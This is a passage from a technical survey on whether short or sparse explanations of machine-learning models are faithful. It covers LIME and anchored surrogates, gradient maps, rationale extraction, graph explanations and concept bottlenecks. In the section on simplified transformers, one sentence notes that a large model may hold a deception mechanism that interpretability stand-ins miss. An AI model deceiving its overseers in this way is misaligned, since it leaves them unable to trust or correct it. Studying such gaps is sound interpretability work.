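A counting argument seems to show that short explanations are nearly always wrong. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a function assigns "yes" or "no" to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. At most 720 of them depend on two inputs or fewer, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and each pair allows 16 rules. Every other function disagrees with each of those rules on at least one combination.

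The argument doesn't show that the disagreement is large. A lender's model might follow the rule "approve if income is high and there is no bankruptcy" for 1,023 of 1,024 combinations, an error rate below 0.1%. The exception might also be a combination that never occurs, such as an applicant who is both under 20 and retired.

For a function picked at random, the error would be large, because fewer than one function in a million agrees with any of the two-input rules on 60% or more of the combinations. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and the patterns it finds in real data are often much simpler. Counting shows that a short explanation can't be exact for every model, so its error on a particular model has to be measured.

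### Fixing the length and checking the fit

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, measured this for linear surrogates whose number of non-zero coefficients can't exceed a budget k. Each surrogate must also give exactly the model's output for the input it explains, a condition they call anchoring. For example, if a model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, an explanation might attribute −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

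They distinguish fidelity error from relevance error. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the model's over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. Relevance error measures how far the model's output on altered inputs differs from its original output, counting only the inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as it gives the original input. Suppose an explanation says the model approved a loan because the applicant's income was at least $65,000 and the debt ratio at most 30%. A relevance error of 0.02 means the model would reject 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions.

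Relevance error is closer to what a reader wants to know, but for neural networks it is too hard to minimise exactly. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise fidelity error, and prove that for anchored explanations

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × fidelity error

In this formula, a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood, the reverse of its role in LIME. The bound holds because the altered inputs that match the original on all k named features make up at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)ᵏ of the neighbourhood, so a low average error across the neighbourhood limits the average error among them. With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at σ = 1, where each value flips with a probability of about 27%, and 1.3 at σ = 3.

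Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each, using at most five terms per explanation. LIME often had a lower fidelity error than their own methods, such as 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. But the output of LIME's surrogate differed from the model's at the explained input in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the difference was more than 1.0 on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1. LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets, and typically about 1.3 times that of the exact anchored method. MAPLE, another local method, doesn't limit the length of its explanations and used an average of 598 coefficients on one dataset.

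They then varied the budget from one term to eight on four of the datasets. The relevance error of the anchored methods fell steadily. LIME's was higher at every budget, and on COMPAS it didn't fall steadily. With eight terms, it was roughly four times that of the exact anchored method. More data didn't help either, since the anchored methods did better with 100 altered copies than LIME did with 100,000. Extra terms and copies improve LIME's average fit over the neighbourhood, but the surrogate can still be wrong at the input the user asked about. A larger budget also can't remove the loss due to linearity.

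The comparison favours the new methods somewhat, because Koriche and colleagues chose relevance as the goal and ran LIME with its default settings, which don't include anchoring. The results also varied widely between predictions (on COMPAS, LIME's mean relevance error was 0.137 with a standard deviation of 0.239), so the consistent direction across datasets is better evidence than any single figure. The budget applies to yes-or-no conditions rather than original features, so two of the five terms could be different income ranges.

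### Smoother instead of shorter

Researchers usually simplify gradient explanations of images by smoothing the map of pixel scores instead of selecting fewer pixels. The raw gradient tends to look like grainy noise. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* treats the result as the gradient of an unseen, smoother surrogate f̃, and defines

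explanation gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the integral runs over the training data. The raw gradient involves no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition.

For most methods no one can write down f̃, so the researchers used a substitute. They calculated the average spatial frequency of each map, which is high for fine grain and low for broad patches, and compared the raw gradient with the smoothed map by taking the difference between their frequencies. The table gives averages over 1,000 pictures for two versions of a small image network. The standard version uses ReLU, a common building block whose response has a sharp corner at zero, and the other rounds off that corner.

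| Method | Standard network: frequency | Standard network: gap | Rounded network: frequency | Rounded network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

On the standard network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps, gave simpler explanations but had a larger gap. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, stayed close to the raw gradient and was just as grainy. The rounded network's raw gradient was smoother than any of the standard network's maps and had no gap. The graininess therefore came largely from the standard network, and smoothing the explanation hid it.

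A gap of zero is weak evidence of faithfulness. The substitute measure ignores position. The researchers count this as an advantage, but it means a map that highlighted the same texture in the wrong corner of the picture would also score zero. The measure also uses the raw gradient as the ground truth, even though raw gradients did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

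### Models with known weights

A tester can avoid such assumptions by explaining a model whose workings are already known. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used logistic regression, which gives each feature an explicit weight. They scored each explanation by the share of its top k features that were also among the k features with the largest weights. If an explanation's top five features include four of the model's top five, the score is 0.8.

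Even this score can penalise a correct explanation. A model may give its largest weight to bankruptcy, but its decision about an applicant who has never been bankrupt may depend mostly on other features. The test also can't be used on deep networks, the models that most need explaining, because they have no such list of weights. For neural networks, Dai and colleagues added random noise to every feature outside the top k and measured how much the prediction changed. Across six explanation methods and three datasets, they found that explanation quality was more likely to differ between groups of people, such as men and women, when the models were complex and non-linear. Good scores on a linear model may therefore not carry over to a network.

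Some tests use data with a known pattern instead of a model with known weights. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with three informative features and seven others that mix copies of the information with noise. The researchers trained a random forest on it, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs, and scored LIME's top three features against the informative features and, separately, against the forest's own ranking. Only the second score measures faithfulness, because a forest can learn from a redundant feature as easily as from an original, and a faithful explanation would then not match the way the data were made.

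Matching a model's predictions doesn't show which features the model uses. In *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (2023), researchers at Johannes Kepler University in Linz trained a random forest to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. They explained the forest with GLocalX, which merges explanations of single predictions into one set of rules. They also ran JRip, which learns rules directly from the data, without using the forest. JRip's rules matched the forest's predictions better than GLocalX's did, and the two sets of rules were very different. JRip had an advantage because it learned from 80% of the data while GLocalX used 20%, and JRip's rules were more complex. Still, a rule set built without access to a model can hardly be evidence of how that model reasons, however often their predictions agree.

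### Matching on familiar data only

A surrogate may also stop matching the model when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying part of a model and running the simplified version as a model itself. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the type of the next closing bracket when its opening partner is at least ten positions back.

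The trained network's first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and its second layer used that depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by reducing the vectors it compares to a few dimensions, which they chose using 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from it, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

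Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention, a change that didn't depend on any data. The simplified model closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so the simplification would have hidden some of the original's failures.

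The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. After training on functions written in Java, the simplified models were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature of the context than for those that draw on many nearby clues. These networks were small by current standards, so the size of the effect in a large language model is uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders and other stand-ins for large models. The original model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

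LIME's fit score has the same limitation, since it measures fit only on the kind of altered copies that LIME generates. A good score doesn't guarantee that the explanation fits real inputs that differ in other ways.

### Exact reasons for single decisions

These surrogates all approximate a model over many inputs. Sun and colleagues instead look for the few features that determine one decision. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares a person with a reference, such as a typical member of the group that gets the opposite decision. One version, SEV⁻, is the smallest number of the person's features that must change to the reference values to reverse the decision. The other, SEV⁺, is the smallest number of the reference's features that must change to the person's values to produce the person's decision.

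In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a model rates an applicant as high risk. The applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000, while the reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000 to $10,000. Giving the reference the larger loan makes it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Reversing the applicant's rating takes two changes, such as a smaller loan and a mortgage, so SEV⁻ is 2. Both counts are exact because the method runs the model itself on every combination it considers.

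The invented model from earlier shows how this is possible even when surrogates do badly. Suppose it approves an applicant whenever f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab is above zero. Checking all eight possible inputs shows that it approves exactly when a and b are both +1. The rule "a and b" therefore predicts every decision correctly, although the best two-term linear surrogate leaves 28% of the variance in the score unexplained. A short explanation can match a decision more easily than a score because a decision contains less information.

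Real models often behave similarly. On a German credit dataset, Sun and colleagues trained four standard classifiers, three of which used up to all 20 features. Average SEV⁺ ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 and average SEV⁻ from 1.29 to 1.74. On a US credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, however, average SEV⁻ was about 4. On COMPAS, they also changed the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest to the reference values, one at a time. On average, about half of the model's seven features had to change before the decision flipped. SEV⁻ is lower by design because it counts only the smallest set of changes that flips the decision.

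These explanations faithfully identify changes that would reverse a decision, but they don't show how strongly the model weighs each feature or how it would respond to other changes. Using a different reference can change the explanation. As in deletion tests, some combinations of feature values may be unrealistic, because changing one feature in real life would change others.

A realistic reference can also hide a model's odd behaviour. DiCE is a method that searches for changes that would reverse a prediction. Sun and colleagues criticise it for an explanation in which a defendant counted as lower risk after their juvenile crimes rose from one to five. SEV⁻ suggested reducing prior crimes from two to one, which is more plausible. But if the model does lower its risk estimate when juvenile crimes increase, DiCE's explanation is faithful too, and it exposes a fault that an auditor would want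 to know about.

Short explanations are also harder to find when some features cannot be changed. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and sex on COMPAS, 34.4% of a linear classifier's decisions could not be reversed by changing the remaining features. Retraining the classifier with an added penalty for decisions that lack a short explanation reduced that share to 3.35%, and reduced the average number of changes needed to reverse the rest from 3.20 to 1.28. Accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

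## Models that predict from a selected part of the input

A post-hoc explanation picks out a few of the inputs to a model that received all of them. A model can instead have an extractor, which selects a small part of the input, and a predictor, which receives only that part. The selection then serves as the explanation, and nothing outside it reaches the predictor directly. Researchers first built such models for text and later applied the design to graphs.

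### An extractor and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained an extractor and a predictor on beer reviews whose writers had given separate star ratings for look, smell and palate. The extractor reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. It then uses these probabilities to sample which words to keep, and the predictor estimates the rating from only those words. In one example, the words that justify five stars for look are "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

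The training data contain ratings but no marked words. Training minimises the average of this cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected or back. A five-word phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, while five scattered words have ten. A higher λ₁ makes selections shorter, and a higher λ₂ makes them more like phrases. Because each word is either selected or not, the loss has no gradient with respect to the selection. Training instead samples several selections for each review and makes those with a lower loss more likely.

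For ratings of appearance, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance, compared with 80.6% of words chosen by their attention weights. These percentages measure the plausibility of the selected words, not their faithfulness.

### What selection costs in accuracy

Discarding most of a text can improve retrieval. Lei and colleagues used the selected words to look up similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum. Retrieval quality was 53.0 out of 100 with the full body of each question, 54.6 with about 12% of the words and 55.6 with about 33%. The titles alone scored 60.0, which suggests that the bodies contained a lot of irrelevant detail. A simpler extractor, which selected each word independently, scored 53.6 with 10% of the words and 52.6 with 20%.

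More often, selection lowers accuracy. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) used the same design to classify beer reviews as positive or negative about appearance. Accuracy was 87.59% with the full text, 83.88% with a selected 20% of the words, and 82.05% with a selected 10%. With a random 10% of the words, it was 65.70%.

Part of this loss may come from training the two parts together, which is unstable. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated them in a method called FRESH:

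1. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word.
2. They keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. They train a second classifier that sees only what they kept.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the explanation is for the second. The table compares the best variants of FRESH and of Lei and colleagues' joint training by F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses.

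| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored within 0.05 of a model given the full text on every task except the film-review sentences. These sentences average 17 words, so the predictor received only three or four words from each. Full film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% selection is more than 200 words, which is a long explanation by most standards. With joint training, the score on the film-review sentences ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point.

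Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, changed the length penalty instead. Their extractor gives each sentence a probability p of selection, and the penalty depends on how far p is from a target share π:

penalty = p log(p/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

This penalty is zero when p equals π and grows as p moves away from π in either direction, so selections end up near the chosen length. An ordinary length penalty often made selections too short. On BoolQ, for example, with a target of 20% of sentences, selections averaged 4% with the ordinary penalty and 22% with the new one. The next table gives F1 scores out of 100, including those of a model that saw only the passages people had marked as evidence.

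| Task | Sentences kept | Extractor's selection | Full text | Human selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 20% | 84.7 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 25% | 62.1 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| Full film reviews | 40% | 84.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 20% | 65.2 | 65.6 | 85.9 |
| Medical trials | 20% | 46.3 | 52.1 | 71.7 |

The human-selected passages gave better results than the full text on all five tasks. A short excerpt can therefore contain enough information, and the extractor's losses seem to come mainly from picking the wrong sentences. The comparison somewhat favors the human selection, because annotators marked passages that support the correct answer, and their choice may hint at that answer. When Paranjape and colleagues gave the extractor human markings for a quarter of the training examples, its scores rose to 88.8 on FEVER and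 66.4 on MultiRC, close to the full-text results. On film reviews and medical trials, its scores remained clearly below the full-text results.

How much accuracy a model loses by using only part of the input also depends on whether the evidence is in one place. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a model to make a separate prediction from each sentence and use the most confident one. On FEVER, its accuracy was 90.1%, against 90.2% for a model given the full text. One sentence is enough to check a claim such as "Joan Crawford has had four marriages." On film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Glockner and colleagues attribute this partly to the small training set, but mainly to the way reviews mix a film's merits and faults. On MultiRC, the single-sentence model scored 66.8%, against 67.7% for the full text, even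 though every question is supposed to need at least two sentences. Both models may be relying on shortcuts in the questions.

These figures date from 2016 to 2020 and come from networks that are small by current standards, but the design is still in use. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) fixes in advance the share of text to select and trains an extractor and predictor together, with a second penalty that favours continuous passages.

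### How the choice of words can give away the answer

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the original design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the predictor, but the extractor receives the whole text, so it can infer the class and encode it in its selection of words.

Yu and colleagues give the example of an extractor that selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. A predictor trained alongside it will learn this code and can classify every review correctly, whatever the words are. The extractor could also select a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The selection would be as short as possible and completely sufficient for the predictor, but it would not explain why a review is positive. A strict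 limit on length would not prevent this, since the code needs only one word.

The usual training objective doesn't prevent this either. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the standard goal as maximising the mutual information between the selected words and the label, or how much the words reveal about the label. A perfect code reveals the label completely, so it gets the highest possible score.

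Yu and colleagues built an extractor that first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words to match. With 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, almost the full-text level, but the share of selected words that agreed with human markings fell from 86.14% to 68.37%. Because predictions improved while the selected words became less relevant, the results suggest that the extractor was encoding the label in its choice of words.

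They also trained a separate classifier on the words that the extractor had left out. On reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, it reached 85.8% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a classifier given all the words, so the evidence was still in the unselected words. Some of this could be redundancy, because leaving out random words gave 83.1%. To address the problem, they added a third network that learns to predict the label from the unselected words, and trained the extractor to make that network fail. This reduced accuracy on the unselected words to 73.6%, while the main predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. The unselected words still contained much evidence, since guessing would give about 50%.

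*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that popular methods that train the extractor and predictor together allow such codes. The paper's alternative, REAL-X, uses a predictor trained to give accurate probabilities for any subset of the input. A lone comma carries little information about a review, so this predictor should give an uncertain answer when given only a comma. A companion test, EVAL-X, can detect when an explanation encodes the prediction.

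FRESH reduces the risk because the word scores are fixed before the second classifier is trained, so training can't produce a code shared between the two. But the first classifier processes the full text, and the second could learn any pattern in the first's scores that happens to reveal the answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers which text the predictor used but not why the extractor selected it. Glockner and colleagues' model leaves less room for a code because no part of it processes the whole document before choosing a sentence.

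Human readers offer another check, because they don't know any code the selector might use to pass the label to the predictor. Jain and colleagues showed people continuous passages that FRESH had selected from film reviews, and the readers identified the verdict correctly 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, the figures were 69% and 65%, against 87% for passages marked by people. The film-review selections clearly contained real evidence, but the MultiRC result is too close to random to show whether those selections did too.

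### From words to edges

A graph network gives each node a vector and updates it with messages from neighbouring nodes. The model can select part of a graph by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the messages passing along it. GSAT, which Miao, Liu and Li introduced in 2022, does this for graph classification. It learns a probability of keeping each edge, samples weights from these probabilities during training, and predicts the class from the weighted graph.

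GSAT's training loss combines the prediction error with the same penalty that Paranjape and colleagues used for sentences, except that a prior r replaces the target share π. The penalty pulls each edge's probability p of being kept towards r rather than zero. With r = 0.7, the penalty is 0 for an edge with p = 0.7, 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept, and 1.20 for an edge that is certain to be dropped. Edges that don't matter for the prediction therefore tend towards a weight of r and still carry messages, so the highest-weighted edges show only part of the predictor's input.

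### How INGENIOUS works

Scafarto and colleagues adapted this idea to models that learn without labels. Their method, INGENIOUS, turns each graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Training repeats these steps:

1. A graph network computes a vector for each node.
2. A small second network takes the vectors at the two ends of each edge and outputs a keeping probability p.
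3. INGENIOUS samples a weight w for each edge from p. It does this twice, which gives two views of the same graph.
4. It makes a third, flipped view by giving each edge the weight 1 − w, using the weights from the first view.
5. The graph network computes an embedding for each of the three views.

The formula for sampling a weight is

w / (1 − w) = [p / (1 − p)] × [α / (1 − α)]

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.8, the first factor is 4. An α of 0.5 then gives a weight of 0.8, an α of 0.2 gives 0.5, and an α of 0.9 gives 0.97. In the flipped view, these weights become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.03.

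The main part of the loss is contrastive, which means that it compares embeddings with one another instead of with labels. For graph i in a batch, with embeddings a and b for its two views, it is

loss = −log [exp(a·b / 0.07) / Σ exp(a·c / 0.07)]

The sum runs over every candidate c, which can be b or either view of any other graph in the batch. A batch of 256 graphs has 511 candidates. The loss is low when a is much closer to b than to any other candidate, so the two views have to preserve whatever distinguishes their graph.

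A second term pushes the embedding of the flipped view away from the embedding of the first view. The information loss is GSAT's penalty, with r falling from 0.9 to 0.7. For whole-graph tasks, a fourth term, the "watchman" loss, trains another small network to use the embedding to recover numbers that describe the graph's overall structure. This term makes training more stable. After training, INGENIOUS stops sampling and uses p as the weight. The weighted graph is both the input for the final embedding and the explanation of it.

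Contrastive learning needs two views that differ, and sparser selection helps to provide them. If sampling kept or dropped each edge outright, with the same probability p of keeping each one, then p/(2 − p) of the edges that appear in at least one view would appear in both. This share is 82% when p is 0.9, 33% when it is 0.5, and 11% when it is 0.2. Scafarto and colleagues describe an ideal explanation as one in which every p is exactly 0 or 1, but the two views would then be identical, so the method depends on some edges remaining uncertain during training.

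### Deletion gaps and edge weights

Scafarto and colleagues tested INGENIOUS on molecules (Mutag) and on two artificial datasets, BA2Motifs and SPMotifs.5. In the artificial data, each random graph has an attached motif, a small pattern that determines the graph's class. They compared INGENIOUS with GSAT, which uses labels, and with MEGA, another label-free method that learns which edges to drop. The table gives the deletion gap and the mean edge weight, which Scafarto and colleagues call the "sparsity index". A low index means a sparse explanation. All results are averages over three training runs.

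| Method | BA2Motifs: gap | Mean weight | Mutag: gap | Mean weight | SPMotifs.5: gap | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| MEGA | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| INGENIOUS | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| INGENIOUS without information loss | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| INGENIOUS without flipped view | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.81 |

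INGENIOUS had a larger gap than GSAT on all three datasets. Its lead over MEGA on Mutag is too small to be meaningful, given standard deviations across runs of 0.18 and 0.12. On SPMotifs.5, MEGA had the largest gap of the three methods.

The gap is a poor measure of whether a model is any good. MEGA's gap was 0.68, but a simple classifier trained on its embeddings was right 33.5% of the time on SPMotifs.5, no better than guessing among the three classes. MEGA's edge weights were also no better than chance at separating motif edges from the rest, scoring 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. The embedding depended heavily on a few edges, which MEGA's weights identified, but those edges had nothing to do with the class. GSAT was the best of the three at finding the motif, with a score of 0.895, yet its gap was 0.06.

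### Does sparser selection make explanations more faithful?

Across Scafarto and colleagues' graph-classification experiments, a lower mean weight was associated with a larger gap. Lowering the prior r made the weights sparser and widened the gap, but slightly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings.

Their ablations, which removed parts of the loss, support the link between sparsity and the gap but complicate the explanation for it. They included the information loss to encourage sparser views, but removing it made the weights even sparser on all three datasets and widened the gap. This is probably because a penalty with r = 0.7 raises the weight of any edge below 0.7. The flipped view seems to have produced most of the sparsity and the gap, because without it the mean weight rose above 0.8 on all three datasets and the gap collapsed.

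The gap is also larger when the weights are concentrated on fewer edges, as the earlier comparison with the Gini coefficient showed. Scafarto and colleagues strengthen this effect by leaving the learned weights in place while they delete edges. An edge with a weight of 0.05 already carries almost no message, so deleting it hardly changes the embedding. On BA2Motifs, the area under the curve was 0.86 when the most important edges were deleted first, 0.72 when edges were deleted in random order, and 0.26 when the least important were deleted first. About three quarters of the gap therefore arose because deleting low-weight edges did little harm. On the other two datasets, the share was about 81% and 64%. Scafarto and colleagues likewise found that sparsity had only a marginal effect when the most important edges were deleted first.

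This is more than a flaw in the test, because in INGENIOUS, unlike in a post-hoc explanation, lowering an edge's score also reduces what the edge contributes. A sparser selection can therefore correctly show that more of the graph doesn't matter. It is much weaker evidence that the top-ranked edges are in the right order or are the ones a good model would use. When Scafarto and colleagues removed the information loss, the score for finding the true motif on BA2Motifs fell from 0.96 to 0.90, while the gap rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The score also fell on Mutag, from 0.77 to 0.56, though with large variation between runs.

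Sparsity isn't enough by itself, either. On BA2Motifs, a version of INGENIOUS without the watchman loss had a mean weight of 0.52 and a gap of 0.39. MEGA's mean weight was similar, at 0.57, but its gap was only 0.06.

The link was even weaker in tasks that classify single nodes instead of whole graphs. The mean weights covered a narrower range, and sparsity had no correlation with the results of deleting the most important edges first and only a small correlation with the results of deleting the least important first. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, INGENIOUS had a gap of 0.12, while a version with only the contrastive loss had 0.31. On two artificial datasets, the two versions differed by 0.03 or less.

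Very sparse selection can also bring back the problem of codes. In a single run on BA2Motifs, Scafarto and colleagues lowered GSAT's final r to 0.1, after correcting how it normalises its inputs. Both motifs in this dataset contain a ring of five nodes, but only one also contains a triangle. The model selected the triangle in graphs with that motif and nothing in the others. Scafarto and colleagues remark that this could count as a perfect interpretation. The selection does separate the classes with very few edges, but the explanation for any graph in the second class is empty.

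### When the smallest explanation is unfaithful

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, study what such models would select if training worked perfectly. They define a trivial explanation as the smallest part of a graph that, when given to the classifier alone, gets the same label as the whole graph. They prove that the training losses of GSAT and several similar models reach their minimum only when every explanation is trivial. The proof assumes that the classifier is always right and that the extractor either fully keeps or fully drops each edge. Under these assumptions, the prediction error is already at its minimum, so only selecting fewer edges can reduce the loss further.

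To measure faithfulness, they change parts of the graph at random and record how often the label changes:

sufficiency = exp(−s)

necessity = 1 − exp(−n)

Here s is the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the label, and n is the share of changes to the explanation that do. Higher is better for both, unlike the sufficiency score for text. The degree of faithfulness is their harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either score is zero.

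Consider a classifier that outputs yes for any graph with at least one edge. If the input is a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation, because that edge alone produces a yes. Its sufficiency is perfect, because the output stays yes however the rest of the graph changes. But deleting it leaves two other edges, so the output is still yes, and the explanation's necessity and faithfulness are both zero. An explanation would have to include all three edges to have any necessity. The same problem arose with the loan applicant who had two separate grounds for rejection, but here the training loss favours explanations with only one edge.

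Trivial explanations can also fail to distinguish between models. Azzolin and colleagues compare the first classifier with another that outputs yes only if every node has a neighbour. Whenever the two classifiers agree on a graph, they have the same trivial explanations. The second classifier outputs no for a graph with three nodes and one edge because the third node is isolated, so a reader would expect the explanation to be that node. But any node cut out of the graph has no neighbour, so the classifier outputs no for each of the three. A trivial explanation may therefore be a node that has a neighbour in the full graph.

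A stricter kind of explanation, the prime implicant explanation, avoids this. The label must stay the same however much of the original graph is added back, and no smaller part can have this property. For the second classifier on a triangle, the explanation needs two edges, because with only one, adding back the third node without its edges changes the label. These explanations give more information about the model, but they are hard to compute and can be very large.

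The two kinds coincide when the task is to detect a motif, as in BA2Motifs, and the motif is present. The smallest sufficient part is then the motif, and adding more of the graph can't remove it. This is a reasonable defence of sparse selection in tasks such as finding a toxic group of atoms in a molecule, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected part is necessary. If a molecule contains two copies of the group, an explanation that shows only one has a faithfulness of zero, as does the single edge in the triangle.

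These results show what is possible but don't establish how often it happens. Trained models make mistakes, and their edge weights are rarely all-or-nothing, so their explanations may be larger than the theorem implies. Measurements on trained models also depend on the score used. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) subtracts Fidelity− from Fidelity+ and treats a higher result as more faithful. The single edge in the triangle scores zero on this measure because the prediction stays the same whether that edge is removed or is the only one kept. As with other deletion scores, the comparison is fair only between explanations of the same size.

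Azzolin and colleagues propose adding a second channel, a readable set of rules that handles properties other than the graph's connections, so that the extractor can focus on motifs. On three artificial and five real datasets, the combined model predicted as well as or better than widely used self-explaining networks. However, the extractor's selections remain trivial explanations, so a second copy of a motif would still reduce their faithfulness to zero.

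## Models that predict through named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first score each input for properties that people have named, such as "has a red breast" for a photograph of a bird. They then predict from those scores alone, so the scores can serve as the explanation. By contrast, a model that selects part of its input shows which part it used, but not which property of that part mattered.

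### How a prediction splits into concepts

In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and the classifier head f turns the scores into a prediction ŷ. The head is usually linear, so it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Training examples need both concept labels and correct answers, because training uses a concept loss, which measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and a prediction loss, which measures how far ŷ is from the correct answer.

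*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the encoder and the head. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels rather than the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the head then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses.

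Suppose a company uses such a model to choose which job applicants to interview. For one man's CV, the calculation might be:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Management | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sports | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Constant | | | −2.4 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

The logistic function converts a total of 1.5 into an 82% probability of an interview. If a tester sets the sports score to zero, the total falls by exactly 1.8, to −0.3, and the probability falls to 43%. The model itself adds up these contributions in its last step, whereas LIME's surrogates only approximate the model.

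### A correct sum with an incomplete label

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of concept leakage in which a score labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Suppose a woman sends the company the same CV, with the same sports on it, and her sports score is 0.6. Her total is 0.9 and her probability of an interview is 71%. The arithmetic is still right, and setting the score to zero would still have exactly the predicted effect. But anyone who read the two explanations would conclude that she plays less sport.

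Joint training can produce such a score because it minimises the sum of the two losses. Lowering the score for women raises the concept loss a little, but the sum still falls if the prediction loss drops by more. Sequential training can leak too, because the head may learn to use any extra information in the scores.

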